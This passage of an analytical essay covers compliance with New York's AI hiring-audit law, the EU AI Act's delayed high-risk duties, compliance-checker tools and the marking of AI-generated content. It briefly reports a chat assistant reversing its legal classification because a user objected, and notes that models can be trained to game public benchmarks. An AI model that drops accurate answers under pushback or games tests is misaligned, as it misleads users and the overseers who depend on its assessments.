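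Even an auditor with access to good data has a lot of freedom, because the rules let the auditor decide how to examine the tool and what evidence to collect (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). One interviewee said it would be very easy to pick records that gave "stellar results", though they would not do so.

The city does not approve auditors. Its rules bar anyone who has worked on the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the software company, but the employer can still choose and pay the auditor, which creates the usual conflict of interest. Some employers had early audits done by another of their own departments, which they considered independent. The final rules exclude an employer's own employees, so these audits should not have counted.

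### The city's enforcement

The city has relied mainly on complaints. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit, summary or notice. But an applicant who got no notice is unlikely to know that the employer used one. According to *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (2025), a law journal article, the agency reported no complaints as of 2024 and has no authority to start investigations.

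In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that enforcement of the law was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that the state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city had missed, while the city had found one. Some of the 17 may not have been violations, since a missing audit breaks the law only if the law covers the tool.

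If all 17 were real, the city's reviewers noticed about 6% of violations. Suppose an employer that ignores the law has a 1% chance of a review in a given year. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a year at $547,500. The expected penalty is then 0.01 × 0.06 × $547,500, or about $330, and an independent audit is unlikely to be that cheap. (The 1% is invented, but New York has many thousands of employers.)

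The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Bre Timko and Dave Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In 2026 the agency also got more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms sell this kind of advice, but the agency is at least better equipped to enforce the law than before.

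The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, which could supply some of the missing evidence. In October the City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that several would require firms to meet standards that nobody had yet defined (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber usually opposes new rules for business, but the history of Local Law 144 supports this objection.

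A change in state law may matter more than Local Law 144 to employers with a poor audit result. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes an amendment to New York's human rights law on practices that put one group at a disadvantage. An employer has to show that such a practice serves a business necessity that a less discriminatory practice could not. The amendment gives employers a stronger reason to replace a biased tool than anything in Local Law 144, but also another reason not to publish the ratio.

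### What the date produced

A month after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, five of them from software companies that the law does not cover. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, but not all of that software falls under the law, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke it.

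These audits support a small industry. Some firms calculate the ratios, and others prepare clients for an audit or certify that one was done properly. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that broader advice on AI pays better than audit help alone. The audit firm Eticas built software to automate the work, and its staff describe the software in Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

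There is very little evidence that hiring tools have changed. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. That removes any bias in the software, but the human recruiters who replace it may be either more or less biased. No study compares hiring before and after the law, or compares hiring in New York with hiring elsewhere. Even a trend in the ratios is hard to follow, because the city keeps no public collection of audits that researchers know of, and some employers and auditors replace each old report with the new one. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and saving the reports.

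Defenders of the law can reasonably say that a first attempt should not have to meet the standard of a mature one. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared it to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to come before the better ones. The law also led people to develop audit methods. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, sets out a general audit procedure and derives criteria for New York's audits from it. Some auditors said that clients who had denied any bias came to accept the results, and that staff began discussing how their company used AI because of the audit. Without a fixed date, many of those conversations would probably have happened later or not at all.

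The law is also a precedent. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still describes it as the first of its kind in the nation, though that does not show that anyone has copied it successfully. Its main value to other lawmakers may be that its faults are now well documented and some are easy to fix. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and that employers file their audits in one public place. Employers could then no longer avoid the duty by changing how much weight they give the result, but job seekers would still need to know which employers use such a system.

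## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: tools built for a date that moved

A company that sells hiring software in the EU will have to do much more than publish an impact ratio. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and, among those it allows, places the strictest duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for areas the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

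The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Companies, universities and the European Commission had already built dozens of tools to help firms prepare.

### What a provider must do

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, summarise the seven main ones, which are in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. For a program that ranks CVs, they might work like this:

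- Risk management: the provider works out what could go wrong, such as the program marking down people with career breaks, and reduces that risk for as long as the program is in use.
- Data governance: it checks the training data for gaps and bias.
- Technical documentation: it describes the program and its tests in enough detail for an authority to judge them.
- Record-keeping: the program logs what it does, so that somebody can later trace a rejection.
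- Transparency: the provider tells employers what the scores mean and when not to trust them.
- Human oversight: a recruiter can understand a ranking and overrule it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the program performs consistently, copes with errors and resists attack.

Technical documentation is a compliance document by definition. The other six duties can lead to working controls, but a provider can also respond to each with just a written policy. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no figures, whereas American carmakers had a limit in grams per mile. This is understandable, because no single figure would suit both a program that screens CVs and a surgical robot, but someone still has to decide what level is appropriate.

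A provider may also lack the information it needs to comply. Many hiring programs now run on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, warn that the company selling the program is responsible for compliance but may not know how the model works. New York's bias auditors had similar trouble getting data from software companies. The amending law requires the seller and the model's supplier to agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will provide, and lets authorities fine companies that don't.

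### Who checks the provider

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. Providers do this themselves for nearly all stand-alone systems, but biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or claim to detect emotions, may need to be assessed by a notified body, the kind of organisation that certified PIP's breast implants. AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure set by the law on that product.

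A provider can also conclude that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk and therefore isn't high-risk. It has to write down its reasons, which an authority may ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. New York's employers could similarly decide that their software did not "substantially" assist a decision, and most of those that answered researchers' questions had done so.

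So the first outsider to examine a CV program may be an official from a national authority, perhaps years after the provider began to sell it. Several countries were late setting up these authorities, which was one reason for moving the date.

### Why the date moved

The main reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards. If a provider follows these European technical standards, its product is legally presumed to conform. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the system does not comply. Without a standard, a provider must decide for itself what "appropriate" means and be ready to defend the decision.

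In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), shows that they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the lack of standards, guidance and national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive and put the rules themselves at risk. The law also gives AI in regulated products another year, until 2 August 2028.

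The Commission's original plan of 19 November 2025, described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), tied the start of the duties to the standards being ready. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for firms to plan for. If the standards are late again, though, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the delay. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, but she was not pleased. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. If she is right that the duties are excessive, firms will have the same complaint in December 2027.

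The opposite objection is that people will go without protection for longer, and an exemption for older systems makes this delay larger than it looks. The high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the compliance date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a single copy of a CV program by 1 December 2027 can go on selling the same version for years without any assessment. By moving the date, the EU also extended this exemption to every system launched in the extra sixteen months. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

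The exemption gives suppliers a reason to launch early and, perhaps worse, a reason not to redesign a flawed product. But they update AI software so often that many will probably lose the exemption fairly soon.

### Where the standards stand

CEN and CENELEC are writing standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. By late October 2026 they had finished one, EN 18286, which covers quality management, or how a company organises and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect on 14 October, three months after its adoption.

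A quality management system can be very useful. If GitLab had made somebody responsible for testing its backups, it would probably not have lost its data. But an organisation can have excellent procedures and still make a bad product, and the standards for testing a system's robustness are still unfinished.

The committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. However, the published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which do little to help a provider meet a compliance date. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026, a year after the finished text was first due.

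The draft standard on cybersecurity went out the same month. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, gives a planned publication date of January 2027. If the standard then takes another three months to gain legal effect, as the quality management standard did, providers will have less than eight months to use it before December 2027. Under the original timetable they would have had about fifteen. So for cybersecurity, at least, the postponement has not yet given providers as much time with the standards as lawmakers first intended.

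To meet their own deadline, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC will skip the formal vote and publish a draft if it gets a positive response in the public enquiry (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They will deal with any comments in the next version, which they will start immediately. They call this exceptional and temporary, and all national members can still comment. But a known fault could stay in the first edition, and a company that builds its tests around that edition may soon have to change them. The FDA's reviewers also seem to have hurried the last steps when a deadline was near.

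The process has also drawn complaints about secrecy. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The case record, which accompanies a reply from the European Commission (2026), shows that she found no maladministration. Outsiders have good reason to want more transparency, because whoever writes the robustness standard will in practice decide much of what the law requires.

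Other guidance will also arrive late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish advice and a voluntary template for monitoring a system after sale, three months before the duty begins. New York's employers had about the same amount of time between the city's final rules and the start of enforcement.

### The medical-device precedent

The EU had already postponed one set of product rules because notified bodies, the organisations that check compliance, could not keep up. It adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017, after the scandal over PIP's breast implants. The pandemic delayed the regulation's start by a year, to May 2021. Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules then had until May 2024 to obtain new ones, but there were too few notified bodies to assess all the devices in time, and hospitals risked losing products they relied on.

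In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest medical devices and the end of 2028 for most others. A manufacturer got the extra time only if it applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed a contract with one by that September. This condition separated manufacturers that were waiting to be assessed from those that had never applied, though it did not prove that their devices were any safer. The AI Act's postponement has no such condition. One would have been harder to write, since a provider that assesses its own system does not apply to a notified body.

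AI in products may face both problems. The AI Act covers medical devices, so some of the same notified bodies will have to assess both the device and the AI inside it. To prevent another queue, the amending law lets bodies that already assess these products check the AI as well, if their existing authorisation shows that they meet certain requirements of the Act. They must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

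Late standards could lengthen the queue for notified bodies. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer keeps this option only by following standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the main AI requirements. If these standards or specifications are not ready by August 2028, manufacturers that could otherwise have assessed their own products will need a notified body.

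### What suppliers built

The most common tool is a questionnaire that users fill in about an AI system to find out which duties apply. Chat assistants do much the same in conversation. Document generators draft the technical documentation or a risk assessment from a few facts. Governance platforms keep a register of a company's AI systems, assign tasks and store evidence, much as compliance automation does for SOC 2 reports. Technical test suites run the AI and measure what it does.

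Regulators supply some of these tools themselves. The Commission offers a questionnaire, and the amending law requires it to write a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, a form that notified bodies must accept. The Commission is also consulting on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain organisations that use high-risk systems must consider whom the system could harm. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that these organisations must use the final template and send the results to an authority, and that the template will become an automated tool. A common form makes answers easier to compare and bad ones easier to spot, though it may also encourage people to fill in the boxes without thinking.

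Governance platforms and document generators are the hardest to judge. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) compares several tools for testing and documenting AI but leaves out commercial tools whose makers do not publish how the tools work. Buyers lack the same information, so these products are likely to be credence goods, like security scans.

### Robustness as a test and as a question

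COMPL-AI, an open-source test suite from academic researchers, breaks the Act down into 18 technical requirements and checks language models against them with 27 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. To check resistance to cyberattacks, for example, it runs the relevant benchmarks on the model and reports a score.

Suppose the provider of the CV program tests robustness in a similar way. It runs 1,000 CVs through the program, records which ones are shortlisted, and runs them again with a few spelling mistakes and a different layout. If 120 of the decisions change, the program is reacting to things that have nothing to do with the applicants, and the provider has a number it can try to reduce. (These figures are invented.) A questionnaire would replace this test with a question like "Is your system robust against errors?", and a provider that had never run the test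 could sincerely answer yes.

A good COMPL-AI score leaves room for doubt. COMPL-AI tests the language model but not the rest of a hiring program, which may fail because of how it reads a CV or calculates a ranking. The benchmarks are public, so a developer could train a model to do well on them, much as Volkswagen designed software to pass laboratory emissions tests. Neither the Act nor any finished standard sets a passing score.

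Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, worked through the Act's requirements and listed ways to verify each one. They distinguish tests, which measure how a system behaves, from what they call controls, which are checks on procedures, safeguards and records. For robustness and safety they list seven methods, and five are tests:

- stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases
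- drift detection, which looks for changes in the incoming data and their effect on the system
- chaos engineering, in which engineers break parts of the system on purpose
- red teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses
- calibration, which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right

For human oversight they also list seven methods, none of which is a test. In one, an assessor confirms that a person can take over from the system at any time. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether a tired recruiter with 300 CVs to read ever overrules the system's ranking. The duty is awkward to test, but researchers could do it by putting some obviously wrong rankings in a recruiter's list and checking whether the recruiter overrules them.

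Some of the tests also require less than their names suggest. For stress testing, the assessor only has to find out whether the system has been stress tested, which a provider could show with a report. The mapping is more useful than a yes/no question because it tells the assessor which report to ask for, but someone still has to read the results or repeat the test.

### Twelve compliance checkers

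In September 2026, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues published the most thorough evidence on these tools, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They searched the web as a software developer might and found 45 online tools that offered to check a system against the Act. They picked 12 that were publicly available, popular, up to date with the final text and able to carry out an assessment. Six came from companies, two from non-profits, two from universities, one from the Commission and one from an individual user of ChatGPT's app store. The best known had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

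Two researchers recorded which articles of the Act each tool covered. The table shows how many tools of each type covered each article.

| Article | Branching questionnaires (6) | Fixed questionnaires (2) | Chat assistants (2) | Technical tools (2) | All (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: banned uses | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 6: what counts as high-risk | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 9: risk management | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
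| 10: data governance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 11: technical documentation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 12: record-keeping | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 13: transparency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 14: human oversight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Most of the tools could tell a provider that its system was high-risk, but each of the duties that follow was covered by only four or five of them. A branching questionnaire, in which each answer determines the next question, works well for sorting systems into the Act's categories but much less well for assessing the quality of a company's training data. None of the eight questionnaires covered robustness, so even the basic question about spelling mistakes would have been an improvement. The chat assistants may be less useful in practice than the table suggests, because they can discuss almost any article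 but only if the user knows to ask about it.

By contrast, the two technical tools could examine evidence but could not determine whether a company's system was high-risk. One was COMPL-AI, and the other compares a system's documentation with a checklist drawn from the Act.

Tao and colleagues then invented six cases: software that reads employees' emotions, which is banned; a CV-screening program, which is high-risk; a shop's chatbot; a general-purpose model; a spam filter; and a model used only for research. They entered each case into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. The average length of a tool's reports ranged from 46 to 1,023 words.

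On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedged wording, such as "may" or "likely", and the averages for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%. These figures are only a rough measure, because legal advice has to be cautious when the facts are incomplete and the researchers' word list was designed for scientific texts. The researchers' stronger criticism is that the reports rarely separated doubt about the law from doubt about facts that the user could have supplied. For example, "this is high-risk if you sell it to schools" is more useful than "this may be high-risk".

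The reports also gave little practical advice. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", only 52 gave an instruction the reader could follow. The rest mostly restated the law. Only four of the eight questionnaires determined whether the user was the system's provider or just an organisation using it, although the two have quite different duties.

Some tools made plain mistakes. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as banned, but the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places. Users had to answer inaccurately to get past the question. A chat assistant classified the same system as banned when running on one OpenAI model and correctly as high-risk when running on a newer one. In another conversation, it changed its answer from banned to high-risk because the user objected. The user was right, but an assistant that changes its answer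 so easily would also help someone who wanted a lighter classification.

None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. At least one questionnaire also produced a compliance score, which a provider could file as evidence even though it was based only on the provider's own answers.

This would be an unfair verdict on compliance software in general. Most of the tools were free and meant for orientation, and one was offered only as a way to classify a system's risk. A small company can still learn from a free website that it is selling a high-risk system, which is important to know. The study did not cover the paid services that some of the suppliers also sell, such as legal advice and governance platforms. The researchers inspected the tools in September 2025, and the makers may have improved them since. One of the two researchers who rated the tools also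 works for a large testing and certification company, which could gain if free tools have a poor reputation. However, the researchers have published the reports so that others can check their work.

Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance", in which a company treats a short report as proof that its compliance work is finished. They did not study any companies, so nobody knows how often this happens. It did happen under the HIPAA Security Rule, where organisations assumed that a security product satisfied the whole law. A heavily hedged report may do less harm here than a confident one, because it at least prompts the reader to consult a lawyer.

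### Language models as authors and judges of documents

Unlike a free questionnaire, a full assessment can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500 per system, according to estimates that Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) cite in *AIReg-Bench*. A language model could do some of the work more cheaply, so they tested how well ten models could judge whether a system complied with the Act.

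The researchers first needed technical documentation, which companies rarely publish, so they had a small, cheap OpenAI model write 120 excerpts about fictional systems for eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act, and the researchers told the model to build a violation into two-thirds of them. Six people with legal training then rated the excerpts, three to each, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

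The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts' median rating for 113 of the 120 excerpts. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86. The weakest, OpenAI's o3 mini, scored 0.62 and was too lenient. It rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Asking another model to be harsh made it less lenient but less accurate in other ways. All ten models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

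The experts sometimes disagreed. One excerpt about credit scoring got a 1 from one expert and a 5 from the other two. Some of the disagreement came from two raters, one consistently strict and one consistently generous. If trained lawyers differ this much over a short text, a provider cannot be sure how an authority will read its documentation. A better language model won't remove that uncertainty, though finished standards might reduce it.

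The experts also rated how plausible each excerpt was as the work of a large European company, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. A cheap model had written credible compliance documents for systems that did not exist. A provider with a real but untested system could produce similar documents in an afternoon. When documents become nearly free to produce, the extra cost of a control (C in the first section's inequality) rises.

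A language model that reads documentation well can catch careless providers, whose documents admit that a safeguard is missing or fail to mention it, but it cannot catch a provider whose documents describe tests that never took place. To catch that, an official would need access to the system itself, or at least to the raw test results.

### What the delay did to preparation

There is little evidence yet on whether firms used the extra time to build better controls or stopped work. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues cite surveys and studies, including work from the consultancy Deloitte in 2024 and the law firm DLA Piper in 2025, as evidence that unclear rules had contributed to delayed investment and uneven preparation. Deloitte and DLA Piper both sell advice on new regulation, so their findings warrant some caution. Both also published before the postponement, so their work cannot show its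 effect.

The banks' welcome doesn't settle the matter either. A bank might welcome the delay because it wants sixteen more months to test its credit-scoring system properly, or because it hasn't started. More time helps the first bank a good deal, but it may only let the second put off a hurried purchase of documents until autumn 2027.

The postponement also gives firms a reason to delay preparing for the new date. To use invented figures, suppose a provider would have to spend €400,000 on testing and thinks there is a 30% chance that the EU will delay the duties again or drop them. Waiting would avoid or put off an expected €120,000 of spending. Most of the small American companies that ignored the last deadline for an audit of their financial controls benefited, because Congress exempted them a few weeks later. Meanwhile, a provider that had its CV program ready for August 2026 has paid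 for tests that its competitors can still postpone, a disadvantage similar to the one the judges feared for Ford.

Providers could use some of the extra time for supervised testing. Each member state must set up at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027, where providers can test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. They receive an official report at the end. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues have built open-source software for running such tests and tried parts of it in a pilot that contributed to one of these reports. Participation is voluntary, and if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, providers of stand-alone systems will have only four months to use it before their duties begin.

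Researchers will eventually be able to compare systems launched just before 2 December 2027, which are exempt, with those launched just after. The comparison would be weaker than those at the Section 404 size limits, because providers can choose when to launch and the least prepared have the strongest reason to launch before that date.

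## Marking AI-generated content: a duty that outsiders can test

The law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties left the duties to mark AI-generated content almost on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, a company that launches an image, audio, video or text generator in the EU has had to mark the output as artificial in machine-readable form. Anyone can generate a picture, save it and look for the mark, whereas a job applicant cannot check how a provider tested its CV-screening program.

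### What applied in August and December

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark their systems' output using a method that is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems), as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. Organisations that use the systems must visibly label deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings that a person could take for authentic. They must also disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest.

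The duty to disclose AI-generated text has a large exception. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the duty does not apply if the text has gone through genuine, documented human review under somebody who is legally responsible for publishing it. Readers cannot see the review, so they cannot tell whether an editor checked every claim or just approved the text.

Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August got four more months to start marking, until 2 December 2026. The stated aim in the European Union's amending law was to let them adapt without disrupting the market. The extension did not cover the duty to label deepfakes, which applied from August. It was also much shorter than the exemption for older high-risk systems, which can last for years. A provider that still fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever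 is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The law firm Cobalt adds that content in circulation before August needs no mark.

### Signed metadata

An image file contains metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture, such as the date and the type of camera. An image generator can add a statement to the metadata that AI made the picture. It then calculates a short code from the picture and the statement, and signs the code with a secret digital key. Anyone with the right software can check the signature. If somebody has changed the picture or the statement, the code no longer matches and the check fails.

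The main format for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that developed it. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the signed-metadata requirement in the EU's code of practice on marking.

The signature protects the statement from forgery but not from deletion. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, note that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Taking a screenshot also removes the metadata, because it creates a new file. A valid signature is therefore good evidence that a picture came from a particular generator, but a missing one is no evidence that the picture is real.

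### Hidden watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. The brightness of a pixel is a number, often between 0 and 255, and nobody can see the difference between 200 and 201. A simple watermark makes the numbers of certain pixels odd or even in a pattern that software can detect. This pattern is fragile because compressing the picture changes many of the numbers. Sturdier methods, which need more computing power, hide the pattern in broader features that image compression preserves, or in the random noise from which many image generators start.

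Plain text has no pixels and cannot carry metadata, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) describes the method that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adapted from Google DeepMind's open-source SynthID-Text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often has several plausible candidates. The watermark slightly influences which candidate the model picks, and over a long passage these choices form a statistical pattern.

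In a simplified version with invented numbers, a secret key divides the candidate tokens into two equal groups at every step, and the model picks from the favoured group 60% of the time instead of 50%. A 200-token passage would then contain about 120 favoured tokens. About one human-written passage in 350 would reach that count by chance. A 20-token passage would contain about 12, which about one human-written passage in four would reach by chance. Short texts therefore cannot carry a reliable watermark of this kind. Even at 200 tokens, a detector that flagged passages with at least 120 favoured tokens would miss nearly half of the watermarked ones, and a school that used it to check 3,500 honest essays of that length would wrongly flag about ten.

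The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that moderate to heavy rephrasing by a model without a watermark also removes the pattern, though the text may get worse. A student who copies an answer straight from Claude is therefore easier to catch than a propagandist who has the text reworded first.

Some critics argue that influencing word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Bontcheva has a stake in the code, but Anthropic, which has an interest in the quality of its product, also says the effect is negligible.

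### The code of practice

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and companies can choose to sign. For images, audio, video and formatted documents, it requires both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because neither is good enough alone. For plain text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), a watermark is enough.

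The marks should survive ordinary handling, such as cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation and back-translation, and printing and scanning. Signatories must also test them against deliberate attacks, including attempts to copy a mark onto other content. A forged mark could, for example, make a genuine photograph of a crime look fake.

Each signatory must offer a free detector. This is perhaps the code's most useful requirement, because outsiders can test a watermark only if they can read it. In the 2025 study, Rijsbosch and colleagues noted that Meta had not released a way to detect the invisible watermark it said it used. Providers may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, while the results are unreliable.

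The code is weaker on how well these measures have to work. It sets no maximum error rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against their own benchmarks. It counts a method as effective if people can obtain and understand the detector's results, but states that there is no "quantitative evaluation metric" for this, and studies with real users are optional. A provider could therefore satisfy part of the code with a favourable internal report. But an authority can ask for access to the marking and detection tools as well as the paperwork, so it doesn't have to rely on the report alone.

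The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the deadline, and adopted guidelines on the law on 20 July. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final code softened some of the duties in the first draft. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the code adequate. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but it does not give them the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission says different national authorities will assess these individually.

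About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November; 103 of the 266 had signed the section for providers (the European Commission publishes the list). The signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, so the total is a poor guide to how much of the world's AI content carries a mark.

### Fifty image generators

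That requires someone to test the output. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators in 2025, about a year before the duty began. They chose the generators from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They requested at least two pictures from each, using the standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. A few systems refused the second prompt, so the researchers asked them for a picture of a flood in Maastricht instead. They examined the metadata, ran the detectors they could find, read the documentation and looked for visible labels.

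| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label | Visible label with no opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Another company's model, named | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Own brand, underlying model not named | 15 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **All** | **50** | **19 (38%)** | **9 (18%)** | **4 (8%)** |

Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their pictures. Google's Gemini was the only one in which the researchers found both metadata and an invisible watermark. The code now requires both, and also requires the metadata to be signed. Some companies used a visible label mainly as a sales tool and removed it for customers who paid.

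Many of the apps used models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both companies had watermarking software for their own models, but the researchers often found no watermark in pictures that other companies' apps made with those models. The law puts the duty to mark content on the company that offers the finished system, which may be a tiny app developer. Building the watermark into the model, as the researchers recommend, would be more efficient because a few models supply much of the market. The code encourages this but does not require it.

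The researchers may have missed undisclosed watermarks, and some metadata may have been lost when they saved pictures from systems without a download button. The sample was also not random, so the 38% figure describes only these 50 systems. But the method is simple and the researchers published their software, so an authority or a journalist could run the same test on the same systems now. Companies would also find it hard to cheat as Volkswagen did, because a tester's request looks like any other customer's.

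The companies most in need of checking may be the hardest to reach. Only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face came from a provider based in the EU. Of the ten developers with their own models, only OpenAI and Google appeared among the code's provider signatories in November 2026. Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI did not, though they may comply in other ways. All four were already marking pictures in 2025. Adobe used C2PA, while the other three each used just one of the code's two layers, either unsigned metadata or a watermark.

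### What the date changed

The largest companies had built tools for marking images before they had to. Eight of the ten developers with their own models were already marking pictures in 2025. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) dates Meta's labelling policy to February 2024. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes existing work on C2PA and Google's SynthID watermark with partners such as OpenAI and Apple. Both are company announcements, but the 2025 test confirms that Google was marking its pictures. These companies had their own reasons to mark images, since several run social networks or search engines that unmarked AI pictures could clog. At most, the compliance date made them add a second layer of marking or a public detector.

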